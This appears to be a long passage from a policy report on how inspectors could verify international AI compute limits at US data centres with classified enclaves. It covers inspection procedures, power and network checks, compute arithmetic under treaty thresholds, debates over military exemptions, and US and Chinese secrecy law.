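If a provider was willing, a president could do much to allow inspections under existing statutes. Allied inspectors could visit Hall A with the provider's consent and any necessary export authorization. The Army and the other services could approve a chip count in Hall B, and the Director of National Intelligence could order a common procedure for halls like Hall C. The government can usually skip the public comment period for rules that involve military or foreign affairs, so a determined administration might make the regulatory changes within months.

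The president could not create new criminal penalties for obstruction, give courts the power to issue treaty warrants, protect providers from their customers' lawsuits or lift a ban that Congress had imposed. Congress could also forbid agencies to spend any money on hosting Chinese inspectors. It has used spending laws to restrict NASA's cooperation with China since 2011.

The next president could reverse anything done by regulation or order, so other countries would want at least the right of entry to be in a statute. Congress could repeal the statute, but only openly and usually with the president's signature.

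### The 2026 bills and the White House accord

American politicians spent much of 2026 discussing outside checks on AI companies, but they meant domestic auditors. The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, for the stated purpose of federal oversight of frontier AI. It grew out of a broader draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July.

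Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (September 2026) reported that senators were considering a different approach, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Published accounts of these proposals describe no role for foreign inspectors.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee, as Mascellino (2026) explained in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump described it as morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the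 auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

None of the four layers involves a foreign government or an international body. Amazon, which runs the Secret Cloud, is also not part of the accord. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

The administration's wider policy makes the executive changes in the table unlikely for now. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that in February Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, spoke at the summit of rejecting global governance of AI in favour of national sovereignty. An administration that changed its mind could start with the auditors. If Congress gave them a legal right to enter data centres and check records, a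 treaty could let an international inspectorate review their work, and fewer foreigners would need to enter the data halls. The auditors would still need clearances and the customers' approval to enter a classified enclave, and other countries would have to trust people the inspected company had hired.

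## Running a managed-access inspection in a data centre with a classified enclave

Nobody has run a managed-access inspection at a data centre under an AI treaty, so a designer has to borrow the procedure from elsewhere. The closest American model is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, which prepares chemical companies for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most of its steps would work at a data centre. The hard part is the classified enclave, where inspectors have to measure from outside or rely on someone else to look inside.

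On the hypothetical campus, inspectors could examine all of Hall A, which is commercial. The enclave would be Hall B, where the Army and two contractors keep Secret information.

### Before the inspectors travel

Once the government has cleared the declaration for release, the provider should check its own figures. Chemical inspectors arrive with a copy of the company's declaration and spend much of the visit comparing it with the plant and its records. Inspectors at a data centre would compare the declaration with delivery notes, maintenance logs and electricity bills. A clerical error in Hall A's chip count would look much worse at a site where inspectors cannot enter one of the other halls.

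The Bureau of Industry and Security also finds it useful for a declared area to have its own name if it is smaller than the fenced site, so that inspectors know the difference before they arrive. A provider should therefore declare "Hall A" rather than "the Virginia campus". A useful declaration for Hall B could give only the position of its outer walls, its maximum power supply, and the number of doors and external network links. Any of these four facts may be secret, in which case the agencies could put it in a classified addendum. If the agencies will not release any of them, boundary checks cannot work, and both governments should know that before a team travels.

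The facility agreement turns the declaration into a plan. It should settle at least:

- the inspectors' route, and what the host will cover along it
- the checks at the enclave's boundary, and who owns each instrument
- the substitutes that the host will offer, in order, if it refuses a check
- the exact questions that inspectors may put to a cleared American or a yes-or-no device
- who decides a dispute, and how quickly
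- a rule that each hall keeps its status from the moment of notice until the inspection ends

The agreement also needs a rule for repairs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check AI agreements, points out that AI chips often fail and that operators want to replace them quickly. An inspector could watch repairs in an open hall but not in Hall B. There, the agreement could let staff make repairs alone if they destroy any memory that might hold secrets and then bring every broken chip to the door for inspectors to count.

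A rehearsal shows whether the plan protects what it should. Government escorts and site staff walk the route, and some of them play the inspectors and write down everything they can infer about Hall B. If they can work out the Army's chip count from a cooling gauge, the host needs to hide the gauge or get the count cleared for release. The handbook suggests, as one option, leaving a sensitive object uncovered and not drawing attention to it, since a cover can make people curious.

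The staff should also cause some faults on purpose, such as a tripped circuit breaker, a dead meter and a broken network link. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a scheme for rival states, warns that equipment faults can look like cheating and calls for tests to find the typical false alarms. A record of what an ordinary fault looks like will help both sides in a real dispute.

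Meanwhile the inspectorate proposes its team and equipment. The host checks citizenship, security assurances and export permissions for everyone on the list. Approving a pool of perhaps fifteen people for a team of five is quicker, because the host can then reject one person without delaying the visit. The working draft suggests that the host could insist on a team from diverse backgrounds, whose members would watch one another.

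### The briefing and the unclassified halls

At a chemical plant, a company representative opens the visit with a briefing of up to three hours, which does not count towards the time allowed for the inspection. The two sides then discuss the inspection plan before the inspection officially begins. A data-centre briefing should include a map of the halls, every change since the declaration and the agreed checks at Hall B. A government official should describe the limits on access, because contractors may not.

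Inspectors should next tour the whole site, including the electrical substation, backup generators, cooling plant and the rooms where network cables enter. They should look for undeclared power lines, pipes and cables, since a hidden supply to Hall B would invalidate the later measurements.

In Hall A, the inspectors count the racks, compare the room's dimensions with the building plans to rule out hidden rooms, and read the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips. They don't need to open every server, because if 1 percent of the entries in the chip register are false, a random check of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors could also ask the provider to rerun some of the jobs in its log and compare the results, as three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten studied would require.

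Inspectors can also interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple and well precedented, but an interview's usefulness depends on how well staff with something to hide can lie.

Full access to Hall A also helps with Hall B, because inspectors can subtract what the open halls use from the campus total.

### Checks at the boundary of the enclave

| Check | What it can show | What it reveals | Main weakness |
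|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area and rack count | The most equipment the room could hold | The room's size and layout | A rack can hold no AI chips or dozens |
| Power and cooling measurement | The most chips that could run at once | Computing capacity, and activity if readings are frequent | Hidden supplies, more efficient chips |
| Network links | Whether the chips could join a larger job elsewhere | The number and speed of the links | No evidence about work inside the room |
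| Sealed doors and cameras | Whether equipment has entered or left since the last visit | When staff and deliveries come and go | No evidence about what was there at the start |
| Chip purchase records | How many chips suppliers delivered | The buyer and the size of the programme | Older, resold or smuggled chips |
| Shrouded walk-through | Whether the room matches its declared layout | The outline and number of the racks | Covers hide the type of chip and its use |
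| Cleared national | Particular facts about the chips or their use | The agreed answers | Inspectors must trust a citizen of the country they are inspecting |
| Yes-or-no device | Whether a measurement passes an agreed test | One yes or no for each test | Both sides must trust the device |

A rack count is weak evidence on its own. Ten racks might hold no AI chips or, if each is one of Nvidia's 72-chip machines, 720 of them. A power meter on the hall's supply line gives a much better limit on how many chips could be running, because chips need electricity. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so temperature and flow readings from the cooling pipes provide an independent check. If someone ran a second power cable into the hall, the cooling system would carry away more heat than the metered electricity could produce.

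The host will care a good deal about how often the meter reports. Harack and colleagues warn that readings taken 1,000 times a second can let someone extract data from a chip running an AI model, but they do not see the same danger in aggregated readings. The maximum reading for each month would be enough to check a limit on capacity.

However, the meter cannot show what the chips did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an Nvidia A100 chip used for different kinds of arithmetic. The most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, mostly because of the number format. An operator can therefore run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saves for hidden work. In the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out as much hidden work as the chip could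 have done openly in the same period.

The limit became much tighter when a verifier could also rerun the declared work under known conditions. But the Army is unlikely to declare its work in Hall B, so a meter there is useful for limiting how many chips can run but not for judging what they do.

Network checks can show whether chips in the enclave could take part in a training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart favour capping the speed of the connection between a group of chips and the outside. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but have only a very slow link to anything else, which can carry text answers to users but not the updates that chips in different places must exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cap by counting cables and examining the equipment that limits the speed, without reading any traffic. The cap would not stop Hall B from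 training a model on its own chips, so it must be combined with a power ceiling.

Seals and cameras keep an earlier chip count valid. A sealed freight door with a camera facing it can show that nobody has brought in more chips. The camera may also record who works in the hall, so the host may want it placed where it shows crates but not faces.

Purchase records work best for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to track new chips from the factory to the data hall, because so few companies make advanced chips and their main parts. The number of chips the seller has sold to a provider, minus the number in open halls, is the number that could be in enclaves. The government may well regard that number as secret.

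Inspectors who walk through the hall with its equipment covered can confirm that there are no undeclared doors or extensions. They cannot tell what the chips are doing because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, prohibited computing leaves no distinctive physical trace.

For a hall like B, the best starting combination is probably a limit on power, a limit on network speed and monitoring of the freight door. Each covers a gap the others leave, and none requires an inspector to enter the room.

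### What a one-megawatt enclave could compute

If the facility agreement limits Hall B to 1 megawatt and each Nvidia H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the hall can run about 710 chips. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40 percent of that speed, the hall can do about 2.8 × 10^17 useful operations a second. At that rate, it would reach 10^24 operations in about 40 days and 10^26 in about 11 years.

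How reassuring this is depends on the treaty's limit on training compute. A former US executive order required reports on AI models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. If a treaty banned training above that level, Hall B would need at least a decade to break it, and inspectors might accept a meter and a cap on network speed. If the limit were 10^24, the same hall could break it in under six weeks.

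The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses the low limit. The treaty would halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, on the assumptions above, would draw about 22 kilowatts. Hall B is about 45 times the size of such a cluster and would pass 10^22 operations in ten hours.

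A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the draft's two limits fit together reasonably well. A power ceiling would have to be far below 1 megawatt to enforce the same ban in Hall B. If inspectors came once a year, the ceiling would have to be about 110 kilowatts, enough to run roughly 80 chips, to ensure that the hall could not finish a banned run between visits.

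Newer chips do more with the same electricity. For example, a hypothetical 2026 chip might be four times as fast as an H100 but need only twice as much power.

| | H100 | Assumed 2026 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, including its share of other equipment | 1.4 kilowatts | 2.8 kilowatts |
| Operations per second at full speed | 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 |
| Chips in a 1-megawatt hall | About 710 | About 360 |
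| Time to 10^22 operations | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Time to 10^24 operations | 40 days | 20 days |
| Time to 10^26 operations | 11 years | 5.5 years |
| Power needed for 16 H100-equivalents | 22 kilowatts | 11 kilowatts |

With the newer chip, the high limit still leaves years for other evidence to emerge, while the low one leaves less than three weeks. The host should therefore have to report any change in chip type, even if the hall's power use stays the same.

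The times also depend on the other assumptions. If the operator can train in a number format that doubles the chips' speed, all the times halve. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kilowatt per H100 would put 1,000 chips in the hall and cut the 40 days to 29. The draft treaty's assumptions about chip speed would cut that to about 12 days. Ten enclaves like hall B, joined by fast links, could reach 10^24 operations in about four days, so a treaty would need a ceiling on the total as well as on each hall.

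Even a high limit becomes less reassuring over time. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^24, which Hall B could finish in about five months. The agreement should therefore set a date for reviewing the limit.

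Measurement error matters mainly under the low limit. A 1 percent error on Hall B's own supply line is 10 kilowatts, or about seven H100s, which is trivial next to 710 chips but nearly half of the draft treaty's limit of 16. On the main supply of a 100-megawatt campus, a 1 percent error would equal Hall B's entire power draw, so the hall needs its own meter.

### A cleared American or a device that answers yes or no

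If inspectors need to know more about what is inside the hall, an American with a security clearance could check on their behalf. The inspectorate might ask whether the hall contains 710 chips or fewer, and the American would answer "yes", "no" or "unable to tell". The Army would have to authorize the answer as well as the visit, because the answer itself could be classified.

Harack and colleagues describe a similar role for human assessors, who would examine sensitive data in a closely guarded building and send out a single yes or no for each judgement. The signal could be as simple as a flag that people outside can see. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban on working for governments or leading AI companies for some years or, in extreme cases, live in isolation.

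Having a cleared American check the enclave is attractive to the host because that person already has a legal duty to keep everything except the answer secret. Inspectors from a rival country would have much less reason to trust the answer, because the American is subject to US law and perhaps to pressure from an employer. The inspectorate could reduce the risk by picking two people at random from a list of cleared volunteers and having them check separately, which might be enough for an ally.

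A yes-or-no device applies a fixed test instead. To check a power ceiling, a sealed box could record the hall's power use and compare each hour's average with the agreed maximum. At the end of each month, it would light a green lamp if the hall had stayed below the ceiling or a red lamp if it had not. A third lamp would show that the box had failed. The readings would never leave the box, and the host could erase them once both sides had seen the lamp and settled any dispute.

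A device to determine what the chips are computing is much harder to build. One proposal, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would place a secure processor beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

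*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that such devices could make oversight more private and more multilateral. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that even the protected processing areas already built into some AI chips need more research before governments can rely on them for this purpose.

Inspectors can learn a lot from yes-or-no answers if they ask enough questions. Ten questions such as "Are there more than 500 chips?" are enough to find the exact number in a hall of up to 1,000, because each answer halves the range of possible numbers. The facility agreement should fix the threshold, so that inspectors can repeat the question but not change the number in it.

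### Trusting a device that the other side has handled

The host may reasonably fear that the sealed box contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors may reasonably fear that the host has altered it so that the green lamp always lights.

Building a meter or recorder from simple parts helps with both fears. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. These devices don't need advanced chips, so the two sides could build them together from older chips that are easier to examine.

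The host can protect itself further by choosing at random which of the inspectorate's boxes to use. Suppose the inspectorate brings ten identical boxes. The host picks one for the hall and takes apart five of the others. If all ten contain a transmitter, the host has five chances to find one. If only one does, the chance that it ends up in the hall is one in ten.

The inspectors should keep the chosen box in sight until they have sealed it in place. On later visits they can check the seals and connect a large heater to the measured circuit. If the heater pushes the hall's power draw over its ceiling and the red lamp does not light, something is wrong with the box.

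In an intelligence facility like Hall C, a recording device normally has to belong to the US government or a contractor. The inspectorate would have to hand over ownership before installation and might never get the device back, so it should finish its own tests on site and keep an identical device for comparison.

The two sides can also avoid relying on a single device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that each side can read the same signal with its own equipment. The host can then confirm that the inspectors receive the agreed hashes and nothing else. If the two sides' results differ, they know something has failed, but not whose equipment is at fault. Harack and colleagues suggest that a third system from a party both sides find credible could provide a further check.

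Random sampling needs similar protection, because a side that controls which records the inspectors examine can hide incriminating ones. A coin-flip protocol prevents this. The host picks a secret number and sends the inspectors a hash of it. The inspectors reply with their own number. The host then reveals its number, and the inspectors check it against the hash. The two numbers together determine the sample, so neither side can steer the choice. If the host won't reveal its number, the inspectors should treat that as a refusal of the check.

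### Designs that keep confidential data on site

Some recent designs would check the computing itself while the host keeps control of its data. *Fingerprinting* describes a gateway that hashes a data centre's traffic, and the host stores the originals. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching data for a private check. Picking 3,200 hashes gives inspectors a 96 percent chance of catching a host that has misreported one record in a thousand.

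The gateway also rewrites variable parts of each network message and adjusts its timing, since an operator could hide information in either. But it controls only the traffic leaving the building, so an operator could still use a secretly trained model inside.

The working draft goes further and keeps the checking on site too. Confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. The host copies the chosen records to a set of computers with no outside connection, which run the agreed tests and release only an answer in the agreed format. Several machines from different makers repeat the work, so that one compromised machine cannot decide the result. Sensors monitor for hidden radio and sound signals and can send the inspectors only an alarm. The target cost is less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. The design is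 still a proposal, and the draft includes a request for readers to find its mistakes.

Harack and colleagues would instead use a second data centre in a neutral country, which both sides would build, inspect and guard. It would work in four steps:

1. Equipment in the host's data centre produces hashes or similar commitments that record what each job used and produced.
2. The host sends the original data, in encrypted form, to the neutral data centre.
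3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, then run the inspectors' tests without showing the data to the inspectors or the test material to the host.
4. Both sides receive the results, and the computers delete the data.

This could suit commercial AI models, but for Hall B it would mean sending the Army's secrets to a building that a rival government helps to run. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that some security problems have no publicly known solution, and that experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. Scher and Thiergart also say that mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve. Checking on the host's premises, as in the working draft, looks more realistic for classified work, though US officials would still have to approve the test computers as a classified system.

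The Oxford report also describes inspecting the hardware before it holds any secrets, which may suit the military better. The two sides would examine a small data centre inside a shipping container, seal it and connect monitoring equipment. The military could then move it to a secret location. If the inspectors lost contact with it for longer than an agreed time, the military would have to bring it back for another inspection. However, a rival could set off a sharp pulse or a small tremor and work out the container's location from when its monitoring sensors reacted.

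A fixed hall avoids that problem. Inspectors could count Hall B's chips on delivery, before the Army loaded anything classified, and then rely on the door and the meter to keep the count valid. They would need no access to classified information, as long as the chip count itself is not secret. This is probably the most useful idea for a provider planning a new enclave.

### Disputes and signs of failure

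In chemical inspections on US soil, the leader of the US host team decides whether a request is reasonable and within the inspection's scope. An AI facility agreement could balance that power with deadlines. The host might have an hour to offer a substitute from the agreed list. If that didn't resolve the matter, the two team leaders might have another three hours to settle it, and then their governments might have a day. The seals would stay on and the meters would keep running throughout.

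If no check can settle the dispute, the host could switch off the disputed chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly requires operators to power off hardware that inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors to keep confirming that it is off. This is one of the easiest things to check in an enclave because a meter reading near zero reveals very little. A military customer would be unlikely to accept a shutdown of a system in daily use, but might accept one for new or spare machines.

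A red lamp or a missing reading can result from a malfunction as well as from cheating. If the host can always blame a malfunction, it can cheat safely, but if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The working draft therefore recommends that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of disclosures, each revealing somewhat more than the last, that continues until they can tell whether the cause was a malfunction or cheating.

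Both teams should worry if a hall becomes classified shortly after the inspectors announce their visit, though the explanation may be innocent, since government customers sometimes arrive at short notice. Under the rule that each hall keeps its status, inspectors should still be able to see the hall before classified data moves in. If it is too late for that, they should at least get the power records up to the date of the change.

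Unexplained power use is another warning sign, since even 1.5 megawatts could run more than 1,000 H100s. Some of the unexplained power will be lost in cables and transformers, and engineers can estimate how much. Inspectors should ask for that estimate before they take the readings, so that nobody can adjust it to match them.

A host that refuses one check and offers another is using managed access as intended. Also refusing the substitutes it agreed to in advance is much more serious. The inspectors' report should list every refusal and what the host offered instead, because a pattern may become clear only over several visits.

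Inspectors can also cause an inspection to fail. Customers' names, guards' shifts and cable routes outside the site have nothing to do with a limit on chips. An inspector who asks about them once may just be clumsy, but one who asks several employees the same question is probably collecting intelligence. The leader of the host team should raise the questioning with the head of the inspection team, and the treaty should let the host request a replacement inspector without ending the visit.

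### After the inspection

Chemical inspectors give the host a draft of their preliminary findings before they leave. The host team and the company check it for accuracy and suggest changes, and the two team leaders sign two copies. The final report follows about two weeks after the inspectors return. At a data centre, a government reviewer would also have to check the draft for classified information, including facts that are classified only in combination. The reviewer should be able to remove facts but not rewrite conclusions, and the report should mark where facts were removed.

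The host then checks for tampering and for anything the visitors left behind. Escorts write down what the inspectors saw and asked. A few cleared people who took no part in the visit should try to work out Hall B's secrets from that record, as the staff did in the rehearsal. If they succeed, the provider has to treat the visit as a possible compromise, and the two sides need to change the facility agreement before the next inspection.

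Chemical companies must tell the US government within 90 days what an inspection cost them, including staff time, legal fees and lost production. For a cloud provider, the largest cost could be lost computing time, since it earns nothing from servers it shuts down for a visit. Negotiators would need those cost figures to decide how often inspectors can reasonably visit.

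## Judging whether the other side could accept the result

Suppose the inspection goes well. The inspectors account for every rack in Hall A, report a maximum power draw for Hall B, and note that Halls C and D stayed closed. Officials in Beijing then have to decide whether that is enough to justify limiting China's own AI training. They will want to know what the closed halls could do, and American officials will ask the same about closed halls in China.

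Whether the other side could accept the result is partly a political question. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

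### Four tests for closed halls

A foreign government would first want an upper limit on the computing power of all the country's closed halls together, because a developer can spread one training run over several sites. The tolerable total depends on the treaty's limit on training, and on how long cheating could continue before other evidence exposed it. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits from four proposals, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If each H100-equivalent does about 10^15 useful operations a second, as Scher and colleagues assume, closed halls could not finish a prohibited run in time as long as they held fewer chips than this:

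| Treaty limit on one training run | Cheating comes to light within three months | Cheating comes to light within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 130 H100-equivalents | 32 |
| 10^25 operations | 1,300 | 320 |
| 10^27 operations | 130,000 | 32,000 |

Much of the disagreement over military exemptions is about which limit to choose. Under the highest limit, a country could keep about 30 megawatts of classified AI computing without being able to finish a prohibited training run within a year. Under the lowest, a single modern rack could be too much. All these figures would have to shrink as training methods improved.

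The government would next ask whether the closed capacity could grow unnoticed. Even after a correct count in January, the operator could bring in more chips in March or replace old chips with faster ones. Some form of monitoring therefore has to continue between visits, such as a seal on the freight door, a power meter or a record of chip sales.

The other side would also ask whether work could move into the closed halls. A developer could legally train a model in Hall A, then copy it into a classified hall and continue training it there. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, which 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete in about 28 hours. Models already move into classified systems for lawful reasons. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) describes a US announcement in May that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google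 and AWS, had agreed to deploy frontier AI on classified military networks. Observers in Shanghai, where Fudan is based, would find it hard to tell whether the models are only run on those networks or also trained there.

Finally, the treaty needs a remedy for when the host refuses access. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can presume, as nuclear inspectors do, that a country refusing to cooperate has broken the rules. That presumption fails if the treaty permits the refusal. Negotiators should therefore attach consequences to refusing the checks the host did agree to, such as a meter at the wall of Hall B. Baker and colleagues suggest gradually more severe responses, from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown of computing clusters or partial penalties.

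As another possible penalty, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that members stop exporting large quantities of advanced chips to countries that inspectors have not found compliant. This would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

A closed hall that fails one of these tests can undermine the inspection of the open ones. Baker and colleagues observe that a cheater will choose the method least likely to be detected, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part.

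### Whether to exempt military computing

US agreements with the IAEA show that the government already accepts that an inspection treaty can exclude secret sites. Applied to AI, this would mean inspecting the large clusters where companies build frontier models and leaving military data centers to each side's intelligence agencies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts that in many cases states may trust their agencies to find the other side's military facilities. Baker and colleagues would also focus on large clusters, covering only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. But they select clusters by size, so their approach would not exempt a large military cluster.

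The best argument for an exemption is that there may be no treaty without one. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). A treaty with gaps could still provide time to prepare. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can enforce a fixed computing limit indefinitely, and see verification partly as a way to understand new capabilities while defences catch up.

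Scher and colleagues reject any sizeable exemption. Their draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive military sites, but still requires the inspectorate to verify that nobody is using those sites for dangerous AI work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also calls for several countries to verify military AI together, and for a system to monitor the computing used to develop it.

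Supporters of this view can answer the political argument by saying that a government would build advanced AI in the exempt halls if it thought the technology could decide a war. Exempting only small sites may not prevent this. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together.

Under the strict draft, however, a challenge inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own halls. If both agreed, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours.

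Others think inspection is a mistake under any procedure. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would cheat while American law made US companies comply. They add that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change in inventory for an inspector to find. According to the article, an AI model largely wrote the section containing that argument. Dodge and Hochberg would prefer to deny China advanced chips.

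Daley identifies a problem that supports caution about monitoring, though without opposing it. Better analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also infer secrets from the same data. If the host releases less data to protect those secrets, more doubt remains, and opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

Disclosing a site can also put it in physical danger. Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain facility for supporting the US military and intelligence agencies, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

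Supporters of inspection have good answers to some of these objections. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the same risk of attack. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that would let one country run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. The argument about inventory is much weaker against a limit on hardware, because adding chips does change the inventory. American law would not guarantee compliance as firmly as Dodge and Hochberg suppose, since the chemical weapons statute lets the president veto an inspection.

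But cryptography cannot hide a building, its power lines or the fact that inspectors went there. If a hall's existence is secret, the opponents are right that no inspection procedure can protect that secret. A treaty could cover such a hall only by including it in a national total.

### Ceilings, separation, notice and outside evidence

A ceiling on exempt computing would set that total. The government could count a secret hall towards the ceiling without saying where the hall is. But the other side would still learn roughly how much classified AI computing the country has, which is a significant disclosure. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the inspectorate passes everything it receives to both the United States and China.

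The government would have to divide the allowance among providers. A provider that used up its share would have to turn away classified customers or remove old chips before installing new ones, and a company that entered the market late might get no share at all. Providers that move chips between classified and commercial customers would also have to count them continuously. The other side would still need a way to check the total, so a ceiling works best when combined with the other measures.

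A separation rule would ban treaty-relevant chips from buildings where classified work is done. Inspectors could then see all of a commercial site, and the host could not close a hall because of classified work next door. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in the START I treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. Harack and colleagues also list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as good practice.

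A complete ban on AI chips for classified work is unrealistic now that military and nuclear agencies want them. A more practical rule would confine those chips to buildings with no commercial AI clusters. AWS, which has separate secret regions, would have relatively little to change. A company that rents out one secure room in a shared building would have to move that room to another building or stop using AI chips in it. Moving might require a second power supply, cooling plant and set of spare parts, along with more cleared staff. A building used only for military AI would also be a more obvious target.

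Requiring notice before a hall changes status would make it harder to hide work by classifying the hall. The requirement could be modeled on the draft treaty's rule for moving AI chips, which requires 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval, and lets inspectors watch the move. Inspectors would then have time to count the chips before the first classified files arrive, and again when the hall returns to commercial use.

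Delay would be the main problem for the provider. AWS promotes its Secret Cloud for Industry partly on how quickly customers can start, and a two-week wait would remove much of that advantage. A rival could also infer from the notice that a new classified contract was coming. A provider could keep an inspected hall in reserve for urgent work, but would have to pay for idle chips. The draft lets countries report emergency transfers afterwards. Without a limit on how often they may do so, they could label any awkward transfer an emergency.

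Evidence gathered from outside burdens providers least, because nobody enters the hall. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, but the image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite missed all four smaller ones in its sample. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 resembles a hospital's, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Satellite images would therefore not reveal a one-megawatt hall like the example in the last section. A site with as many as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might also escape detection if it were deliberately hidden.

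Supply records are more promising for enforcing a ceiling, because inspectors could subtract the chips in open halls from a country's total, as they would for a single provider. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that perhaps a million existing chips have no known owner, nearly eight times the largest number in the table above. To keep more chips from going missing, Baker would allow data-centre chips only in declared places such as factories, data centres, stores and disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them.

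Providers would have to open their purchase and repair records, which could reveal prices and expansion plans to competitors. The evidence would also be uneven between countries. Wasil, Reed and colleagues note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that a country can evade customs checks by making chips at home or using older ones. China makes some of its own AI chips, so the United States would need access to Chinese factories as well as to foreign suppliers' sales records.

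### What Chinese law would let Americans see

Suppose American inspectors ask a Chinese cloud company to let them count the chips in three halls: one commercial, one for a provincial government and one for the army. Like an American provider, the company would need official permission for the secret halls. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in February 2024 and in force since 1 May 2024, covers secrets about national defence, foreign affairs, economic development, science and technology, and anything else the state secrecy department designates. Other state rules govern giving secrets to foreigners, and the Central Military Commission makes the secrecy rules for the armed forces.

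Permission from the secrecy authorities might not be enough even for the commercial hall. The 2024 revision also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers illegally providing foreigners with state secrets, intelligence or other data "relating to national security and interests", a phrase the law does not define. A chip count could fall under that phrase, so a careful company would ask for written approval before showing Americans anything.

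Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. It is unclear whether treaty inspectors would count as such a body, but US government inspectors might. Unauthorized disclosure can lead to a fine of up to five million yuan and the loss of a business licence. If the records include "important data", sending them abroad requires a separate security assessment. But Article 36 also requires officials to handle foreign requests under China's treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, so an AI treaty could provide the legal basis for approval.

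| Issue | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of secrecy | Three, by expected damage | Three, by expected damage |
| Facts that become secret in combination | Officials may classify a compilation | Agencies must guard against leaks from combining data |
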